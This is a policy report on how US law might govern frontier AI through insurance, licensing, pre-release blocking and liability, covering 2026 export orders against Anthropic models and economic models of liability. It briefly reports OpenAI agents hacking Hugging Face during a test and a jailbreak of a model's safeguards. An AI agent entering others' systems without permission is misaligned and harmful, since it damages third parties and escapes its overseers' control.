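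In the CSIS paper, which was funded by Fathom, the non-profit behind California's SB 813, Gregory Allen recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop with layers like those of Price-Anderson. He takes his figures from a 2026 report by insurers, AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, summarised on GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* page. The suggested amounts are roughly $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions, which are close to the nuclear ones. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

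The SAFETY Act has influenced proposals for private auditors. Allen cites it as a precedent for giving legal protection to AI systems that pass an independent check. Ohio's House Bill 628 is the closest imitation. An audited company would get a presumption against tort liability for the kinds of harm the audit covered, and a claimant could defeat it only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, material misrepresentation to the auditor, or concealment of risks discovered later. The main difference is that a private organisation, rather than DHS, would grant the approval. The Ohio bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

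### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accidents are easy to recognise. Everyone knows where the reactors are, and a release of radiation from one of them is a single event with one responsible operator. CSIS points out that a defect in a popular AI model could cause thousands of losses at once, in businesses with no common regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". The MGM cases show how a law's trigger can cause trouble, as does the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war. Merck and its insurers settled that dispute, which concerned about $1.4 billion, in January 2024.

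Some AI disasters would fit the nuclear model better. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, investigators could trace the damage to one developer and one test. Trout's proposal targets catastrophes. A statute could define some of these fairly precisely, for example by the type of weapon involved, but a scheme for every loss that AI causes would be much harder to write.

Nuclear insurers can also apply agreed engineering standards. They send specialised engineers to inspect plants and share the recommendations with the owners. For AI, CSIS finds no widely accepted way to assess a deployed system's risk so that an insurer can price it. AIUC has written its own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter, but the standard is too new to show whether customers who meet it have fewer losses. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models,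 so an insurer may be unable to test the models that worry it most.

The third gap is in the data. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, including whether the frequency of losses can be predicted. Reactor insurers had the same problem in 1957, and still have very few large accidents to learn from. Trout reports that they price the risk largely by modelling how an accident could happen. These models estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and which combinations of failures would release radiation. No one has a comparably reliable account of what causes a language model to misbehave.

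Insurers have responded to this uncertainty by withdrawing cover. More than 60 groups of American property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI from their policies, and OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of cover, less than a single nuclear site must carry. Ordinary policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but this does little harm to victims because a compulsory policy covers them instead. Nothing yet replaces the cover that AI exclusions remove. Allen would therefore start with a national database of AI incidents and delay the federal backstop until the database contained enough losses to set the layers. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated, since existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialised market is forming, as one did for cyberattacks.

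Cyber insurance suggests that an insurance market can grow without making anyone safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied it for lessons about AI, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security of their customers and enforced those requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. Trout's single insurer would avoid the competition that caused much of this, but it would still need to know which precautions to require.

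## Licensing and pre-release approval of AI models

No American statute requires an AI developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, whereas a company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor. Several proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have required such permission from AI developers, but none became law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order that led the company to withdraw two models from all its users. Congress has since been debating when the government should be able to stop a release, and who should decide.

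### What a licence would cover

A licence could apply to the data centre, the training run or the release. In an example from Smith's *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A regulator could also issue a single licence at the start, with conditions for the later stages, or license only the release and ask then how the developer had trained the model.

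Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warns against regulating only the release of models, because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre while the developer was still training it. A release licence would also have done little about the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test. Smith would require developers to secure their models against theft, test them during training and before release, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, also called for licensing in a 2023 framework.

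### The Center for AI Policy's draft bill

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a much more detailed scheme in April 2024. Its draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into four tiers. The blogger thezvi went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
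| Low concern | Initially, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Initially, those at or above 10^24 that meet no higher test | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier | Get permits |
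| Extremely high concern | The agency would define these within 12 months | The agency would set the conditions for release within 30 months |

A developer of a high-concern model would need up to four permits: for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the release. To get the training permit, the developer would have to state the most capable system it intended to build, explain why that would be safe, and set a limit on computing power. It would also need a plan for unexpected results, including a possible halt. To get the release permit, it would have to offer evidence that the model behaved well under plausible conditions and that the developer could shut the model down.

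Three randomly chosen officials would review each application within 60 days, with help from technical experts. They would score it against published criteria, including the applicant's reputation, and could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for changes. A developer could appeal a refusal to a board that could consider the case afresh, and then go to court. Any substantial change to the model or its users would require a new permit.

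The fast track was for specialised systems, such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars, and its application form would be less than two pages long. The fast track is close to a general permit, although each developer would still have to apply. thezvi objected that the draft sorted these systems by purpose, when the danger depends on what a system can do. The list included image generators, for example, which he thought could be dangerous.

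Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, but training one without ever applying would be only a misdemeanour. A developer that expected a refusal might therefore have been better off not applying. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt all frontier AI work for up to a year without Congress's approval.

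### Why make developers ask first

Licensing makes the most sense if some of the harm is irreversible. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and damages are a poor remedy for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns. Victims who sue must also prove that the developer was careless, usually with documents the developer holds. An applicant for a licence must instead show that its model is safe enough, and cannot release it if the evidence is unclear. It seems fair to put this burden on the developer, which knows the most about the model and profits from releasing it.

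Whether a licence is worth its cost depends heavily on how well reviewers can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one frontier model in 500 would cause $500 billion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion per model. If reviewing each model costs $300 million in paperwork and lost benefits from delay, the review pays for itself when reviewers catch more than 30% of the dangerous models. But if they caught half of the dangerous models and also refused one safe model in 20, each worth $10 billion to the public, the refusals would add about $500 million to the cost per model, and the public would lose overall.

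Licensing is difficult mainly because nobody knows the real figures. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of testing AI was "very much in its infancy" and that leading developers still discovered problems after release. The methods have improved since, but trade groups and insurers still complain of a lack of agreed standards. Smith proposed continuing to test models after release and spending much more on research. The Center for AI Policy would have required its proposed agency to update the criteria at least once a year.

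The objection is weaker for licence conditions on security than for conditions on a model's behaviour. Computer security is a mature profession, so an official can judge fairly well whether a developer has protected a model's weights from theft. Judging whether the model will behave well in untested situations is much harder. Reviewers would therefore make fewer mistakes if a licence concentrated on security, although it would prevent a narrower range of harms.

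### Delay, entrenchment and favouritism

Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, a developer that applied for the training, weights and release permits in turn could wait 180 days in total if the agency met its deadlines, though the draft allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to do so. Agencies often take longer than 180 days, as the Army Corps of Engineers does on average with standard individual permits. A developer could save some time by preparing its later applications while training the model. But models change almost weekly, and it is unclear how many of those changes the agency would count as substantial.

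A licence can also protect established companies from new ones. Smith worried that complicated rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies", since these can most easily afford lawyers and outside testers. The Center for AI Policy's draft offered fee exemptions for research and open-source projects, and support for small businesses. The exemptions would not have helped a newcomer that lost points for having no reputation. Developers who publish their models' weights would have had even more trouble, because they cannot monitor or shut down other people's copies. Under the draft, officials had to weigh the benefits of openness, but thezvi thought that an open-weight model dangerous enough to need a permit could not plausibly pass the agency's tests.

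Critics also feared that a president would use licences to reward friends and punish enemies. thezvi, who supported much of the draft, thought its scoring system could be a first step towards denying Elon Musk a permit. But he also saw the case for discretion, because a developer can satisfy a fixed set of rules while ignoring their purpose. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the whole scheme an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for censorship before publication. thezvi thought this was a false alarm, but American courts have treated some computer code as speech, so a licensing law would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

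thezvi had a complaint from the opposite direction. He thought that the appeals favoured developers, who would get several chances to overturn a refusal, although the worse mistake would be to approve a dangerous model. Another reader of the draft, Jules Robins, pointed out that a second official at the agency could challenge its head for being too lax.

### The Commerce Department's orders of June 2026

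On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers before new models were released. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

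Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. He ordered the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

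Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had acted after a researcher at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could do the same. It complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a report, from a single source, that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the government had never raised this concern.

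On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 had been restricted for 18 days.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary cooperation, but did not publish it.

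### Legal authority and the right of appeal

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

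Both were a stretch. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, and a bill that would give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

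Anthropic had few formal ways to contest the order. Under the export regulations, a company can appeal to an under secretary of commerce, but the under secretary works for Lutnick, who had signed the letter. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on the first ground. Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met officials three days after the letter. Negotiating was probably faster than going to court, but it left the legal questions unanswered.

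OpenAI had nothing to appeal, because the government had only made a request.

### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these events a "de facto licensing" system that is voluntary "in name only". It argues that OpenAI agreed to the government's request knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. It also warns that the administration could hypothetically use secret criteria to favour a company the president's family had invested in, or to give one political party early access to a model. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

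The administration says it has no licensing system. The June order disclaimed one, and the letter to Anthropic took the form of an export control, which restricted foreigners' access to the models but not Americans'. When Lutnick relaxed the control, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place, which suggests it was a temporary response to a particular danger. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate to regulate technology companies.

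The critics are largely right about Anthropic. The letter explicitly required a licence, and because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones, it stopped domestic use as well. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker, since it could legally have refused. But a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product overnight may feel it has to comply with a request.

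The Center for AI Policy's scheme would have been stricter in most respects, but it included published criteria, a deadline and an appeal to people outside the original panel. Hoefer points out that when officials make policy through individual orders, the accumulated decisions begin to work like a rule that nobody has had the chance to comment on.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

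The accord would provide no penalty for companies that broke their promises and no stated legal protection for those that kept them. A company that kept its promises might hope for goodwill from a government that could send it an export letter. If a company publicly claimed to follow the accord and did not, regulators could perhaps accuse it of deceiving consumers, but only under ordinary consumer law.

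Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups had written to Senate leaders asking for stronger measures. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### Release unless the government objects

Two drafts from autumn 2026 would let developers release models without permission but give the government a way to stop them. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated one, and Anthropic wrote the other.

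The senators' draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and developers to be able to challenge its decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. These details come from unnamed aides and lobbyists, and the senators had published no text when Stan (2026) summarised the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

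Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would limit the government more. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

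| Scheme | May a developer release a model without approval? | Who can stop it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's draft, 2024 | Not if it is of high concern | The agency, by refusing a permit | The developer has not shown that the model is safe enough |
| Export letter, June 2026 | Yes, until a letter arrives | The commerce secretary | Risk to national security, with no published test |
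| White House Accord | Yes | Nobody, under the accord | None |
| Senate draft | Yes, unless the government blocks it | The government, subject to a court challenge | The model is unsafe, in a sense still under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent catastrophe of a listed kind |

The two drafts differ mainly in whether a model can be used while the parties argue. Under the Senate draft, a blocked model would presumably stay blocked unless a court intervened, so delay would hurt the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the government won, and the public would bear the risk. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, so this difference might not last long if the evidence was strong. It would last much longer if the evidence was uncertain, as it usually is with a new model.

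If Anthropic's draft had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that one jailbreak created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Anthropic would have replied that withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little because other models could do the same things. The department would probably have lost. Whether that is a fault in the draft depends on whether the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic claimed. The draft might not have ruled out the export letter, because the letter formally restricted foreigners' access and left Anthropic to shut the models down.

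Safety advocates attacked the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The journalist Shakeel Hashim judged the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act because it would make models harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

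Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's pre-emption clause, which was "not precise enough". The rewrite would not address the complaints about blocking models or about evaluators.

Some judicial check is still a good idea after the events of June. The obvious compromise is to let the government act without a judge's approval for a short, fixed period. For example, a law could let the commerce secretary suspend a model for ten days, after which it would return to the market unless a judge extended the suspension. The government would then have to produce its evidence quickly, and the developer would know how much it could lose.

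Neither draft has moved far. Cruz and Klobuchar said in late September that they had no agreement and that no committee would act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz still hoped for a deal on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). The Democrats who take control in January 2027 favour stronger rules, but they will hold only 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump has suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.

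### Whether a licence should bar lawsuits

A developer that had satisfied a federal regulator might argue that nobody should be able to sue it for releasing its model. The Supreme Court has ruled in opposite ways on similar arguments about medical devices and drugs, both of which need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel during heart surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. The federal statute on medical devices forbids states to impose any safety "requirement" that differs from the federal ones. The Court held that duties under negligence and strict liability count as requirements, so Riegel's claims failed. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

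Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug and its warning label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let her keep the damages she had won from the manufacturer. Congress had not written a similar pre-emption clause for drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without the FDA's permission. The Court also reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after the drugs go on sale, and that lawsuits reveal unknown dangers.

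A licence for AI would therefore not automatically protect a developer from lawsuits, and much would depend on the wording of the statute. If Congress pre-empted state "requirements" about catastrophic risk, as it did for medical devices, a court might dismiss negligence claims that the sponsors had meant to preserve. The wording also matters in the senators' draft, which would not create a licence but would block some state laws on the risks of AI.

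AI development is closer to *Wyeth*. Suppose an agency licensed a model in March, the developer learned in May that a new jailbreak let people use it to attack water systems, and such an attack happened in July. The agency could not have considered the jailbreak in March. If the licence barred all claims, the developer's only financial reason to act in May would have been fear of the regulator. If it barred only claims about dangers that the agency had examined with full information, the victims could still sue over the two months of inaction.

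Even that narrower protection would be worth giving only if the agency's review was thorough. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a much quicker process, which took about 20 hours on average and mainly checked that the device resembled one already on sale.

A licensing law could also hinder repairs to AI models. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred claims against makers of generic drugs because, unlike Wyeth, they could not change their labels on their own. An AI developer that needed a new permit for each substantial change could likewise argue that it had not been free to fix a known weakness. The law could avoid this by letting developers add safeguards immediately and report them afterwards.

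The Center for AI Policy's draft would have given licence holders no protection from lawsuits. It would have made developers strictly liable for harm, with an exception for genuine errors, and let the agency require them to carry insurance. Nuclear operators are in a similar position, but their liability is capped.

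## Harms spread over many victims

Immunity from lawsuits is valuable to a developer only if victims would otherwise sue and the developer could pay them. Neither is certain with AI. Someone who loses $300 to a fraudster may never learn that a language model wrote the messages, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer before most of the victims got any money.

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, studied these weaknesses in accident law long before anyone worried about language models. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he compared liability, which makes a firm pay after it causes harm, with regulation, which tells it beforehand what precautions to take. He thought the choice should depend on four considerations:

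- whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run.

### Applying the four considerations to frontier AI

Liability works well when the firm knows the most, because the firm can decide which precautions are worth their cost. An AI developer usually knows far more than any official about how it trained a model and how the model failed in tests. A government may know more about other things, such as foreign hackers' plans. There may also be dangers that neither has thought of. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that AI's harms are so unpredictable that liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of them. But a regulator cannot write a rule against an unforeseen danger either, so this is a weak argument for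 regulation.

The developer's better knowledge is also a stronger argument for strict liability than for negligence. As Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm. In a negligence case, it must also work out how careful the firm should have been, which may be as hard for a judge as for a regulator.

Trout considered whether AI developers could pay a claim for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown a great deal since. An engineered pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage, more than any of these companies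 could pay.

Firms can also arrange their business to reduce their exposure to liability. In 1990, when Congress was about to remove the effective limits on liability for oil spills, Shell announced that it would carry less oil to the United States in its own ships. A developer might similarly try to leave its riskiest products to a separate company with few assets.

Victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace, appears only after many years, or costs each of them too little to justify a lawsuit, as Shavell (1983) observed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people often turn to AI for legal help because they cannot afford a lawyer, but they would need one to sue over bad advice. Many companies that offer such help also limit their liability in their terms of service.

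If harm is rare, liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts get involved only after someone is hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year. However, the cost of lawsuits rises with the number of victims. If pollution affects millions of people, Shavell thinks measuring each person's loss would probably cost more than the alternatives, even in a class action. The same is probably true of a million small frauds.

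### Which harms are diffuse

A harm is diffuse if it is spread over so many victims, or is so hard to trace, that few victims sue. Not every large AI harm is diffuse, and liability can fail for other reasons.

| Harm | Is it diffuse? | Would victims sue? | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that takes a little money from each of many people | Yes | Few would | Usually |
| A break-in at one company | No | Often, if the loss is large | Usually |
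| A catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns | Usually not, if the cause is known | Most would | No |

Fraud is the clearest example of diffuse harm. The victims are often not the developer's customers, so the developer does not lose their business. Trout argues that competition already pushes developers to fix faults that annoy their customers, such as invented facts, but gives them much less reason to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Kolt, a legal scholar, warns in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that AI systems that talk to millions of people could subtly change a society's values or influence its elections. A voter could hardly sue over such effects, so some diffuse harms may leave nobody with a legal claim.

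The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, had one main victim, which knew what had happened and which company's agents had done it. Even so, Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

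Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court to use California's unfair competition and computer access laws to bar OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California generally lets private parties sue for unfair competition only if they have lost money or property themselves. LASST does not claim to have been hacked, so it may struggle to show that it can bring the case.

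An identifiable victim therefore does not guarantee a claim for damages. The possibility of a lawsuit may still matter, because it gives a victim something to bargain with. If OpenAI had been immune, Hugging Face could have threatened little except bad publicity.

In a catastrophe, the problem with liability is usually that the developer cannot pay for all the damage, not that the harm is spread over too many victims. The families of people killed by a nerve agent have a strong reason to sue, and they know whom to sue if investigators know which model helped the killer. But a developer with $10 billion of assets loses the same amount whether it does $10 billion of damage or $500 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

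Trout doubts that this is the main reason developers neglect catastrophes. He suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If he is right, making developers pay more after a disaster would improve their behaviour less than economic theory predicts, which is a reason to require specific precautions.

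### What immunity is worth when few victims sue

Shavell's model shows how these problems weaken a firm's incentives. Let *x* be what the firm spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, *D* the harm, *A* the firm's assets and *q* the probability that it has to pay damages. The firm chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*D*, *A*),

where min(*D*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *D*. If *q* is below 1, or the harm exceeds the firm's assets, the firm spends too little.

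The same terms determine what immunity is worth. In the opening example, the developer faced a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion harm and a 50% chance of being held liable for it. Immunity was therefore worth $10 million a year, so the developer accepted a scheme that cost it $6 million.

Suppose instead that the $2 billion consists of two million frauds of $1,000 each. Few victims can trace their losses to the developer, and the chance that it has to pay falls to 5%. Immunity is now worth 0.01 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $1 million a year, so the developer declines.

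If the chance is 50% again but the developer has only $200 million of assets, it can lose at most $200 million. Immunity is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $200 million, which is also $1 million.

| Chance that the developer has to pay | Its assets | Yearly value of immunity | Does it join for $6 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| 5% | Over $2 billion | $1 million | No |
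| 50% | $200 million | $1 million | No |
| 5% | $200 million | $100,000 | No |

A developer that could pay in full would join only if its chance of having to pay were above 30%. A developer with a 50% chance of having to pay would join only if it had assets of more than $1.2 billion.

The precautions are still worth taking in every row, because they cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.6%, which prevents $8 million of expected harm for $6 million. But in the second and third rows they would save the developer only $400,000 in expected damages, so it would not take them voluntarily or in exchange for immunity. Immunity is therefore least attractive to firms when private lawsuits are a weak deterrent, and a regulator that wanted the precautions would have to require them or offer a different incentive.

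### Legal uncertainty and the cost of defence

One objection is that immunity protects a firm from uncertainty as well as from the damages it expects to pay. Ball argues that a single bad ruling could set back the American AI industry by far more than a month. He points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and local governments. A cautious firm might well pay more than its expected liability to avoid such uncertainty.

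Immunity also saves the developer the legal fees for cases it would have won. In the example with two million frauds, immunity would have to be worth another $5 million a year before the developer joined. A 10% chance each year of a mass lawsuit that cost $50 million to defend would be enough. This seems possible for a famous company that many people would like to sue.

The objection is sound when many people sue and most of them lose. It may even be the best argument for immunity, because the public would get the precautions while victims gave up claims that rarely succeeded. But it is much weaker for frauds that nobody traces to the developer, because the developer isn't sued over them and so has no defence costs.

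Immunity also saves those costs only if a judge can dismiss a claim early. If the developer must first prove that it met every condition of the scheme, it will still need lawyers, documents and expert witnesses. A rebuttable presumption would save even less. A regulator could reduce some of the uncertainty by stating clearly which precautions it expects, without offering immunity.

### Substitutes for lawsuits by victims

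Public enforcement can substitute for private lawsuits because a state attorney general does not need each victim to find a lawyer, but fines imposed only after an accident would have to be very large. In the fraud example, the developer causes an expected $20 million of harm a year and expects to pay $1 million in damages. To make up the difference, the state would have to fine it $1.9 billion after every such accident, which is 1,900 times California's maximum for a single violation.

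Fines for missing precautions can be much smaller, because the state does not have to wait for an accident. Skipping the $6 million of precautions saves the developer $5.6 million a year, after the extra damages it expects to pay. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, a fine of a little over $11 million would make the precautions worthwhile. That fine is still more than California could charge for one violation. Shavell adds that the threat of prison may work better than fines for people with little money to lose.

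Compulsory monitoring could make lawsuits more effective instead of replacing them. For example, a law could require developers to keep records that let investigators trace a fraud to a particular model and account. If the chance that the developer had to pay rose from 5% to 40% as a result, immunity would be worth $8 million a year and the scheme would attract the developer again. However, the records would put users' privacy at risk, and developers of open-weight models could not keep them.

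An insurer can do some of the monitoring if the law requires developers to buy insurance. Shavell warns that this works only if the insurer can see what precautions a firm takes and set its premiums to match. If the insurer cannot, which may be true of AI insurers today, compulsory insurance can make the firm *less* careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. It could then even be better to forbid firms to buy insurance. Requiring a minimum level of assets instead would shut out some small firms whose products do more good than harm.

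A fee on risk avoids the need to find victims and much of the problem of limited assets. The firm pays the expected harm each year, whether or not an accident happens. In Shavell's example, a company with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. It could not pay for the damage, but it could pay a fee equal to the expected harm of $10,000.

For the AI developer, the fee would be 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, which a company with $200 million could pay for a while even without other income. The $6 million of precautions would reduce the fee to $12 million, so the developer would take them. It would also adopt the further $1 million measure that immunity gave it no reason to adopt, because that would cut the fee by another $4 million. Unlike immunity, the fee gives the developer a continuing reason to make improvements that the regulator did not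 think to require.

To set the right fee, the regulator has to know the risk. If the true chance of an accident were one in 10,000, the correct fee would be $200,000, a hundredth as much. Nobody can currently measure such chances for AI with any confidence. A fee based on computing power would be easy to calculate but would not reward a developer for making its model safer. Trout has proposed a similar scheme for disasters too large for private insurers, in which the government would charge developers premiums that reflect their risk and spend part of the money on safety.

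A compensation fund could help victims who can prove that they lost money to AI fraud but not which model the fraudster used. If all developers paid equal shares into the fund, none would save money by being careful. Basing each developer's contribution on its risk would restore that incentive, but would raise the same measurement problem as the fee.

Finally, a regulator could set a limit on the total harm from all the firms it covers, which the general permits for wetlands mostly fail to do. It could estimate total losses to AI fraud by surveying households, without tracing each case, and tighten the rules for every developer if losses passed the limit. But careful firms would suffer for the failures of careless ones, and each firm would have only a small effect on the total.

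For catastrophes, the limit would have to apply to the risk, because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. To keep the combined chance below 1%, each developer would have to reduce its own to about 0.1%. A regulator that examined each developer separately might accept a 1% risk from all ten, and so allow the combined risk of nearly 10%.

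### Combining liability with regulation

Economists have asked whether liability and regulation are substitutes, so that a government should choose one, or complements that work best together. In Shavell's model they are partly substitutes and partly complements. The regulator cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for everyone. Without liability, the safest firms spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous ones spend too little.

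Adding liability makes some of the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires, because they would face larger bills after an accident. The regulator can then relax the standard, which saves the safer firms some unnecessary expense. Liability and the standard can therefore partly replace each other, but using both is usually better than using either alone.

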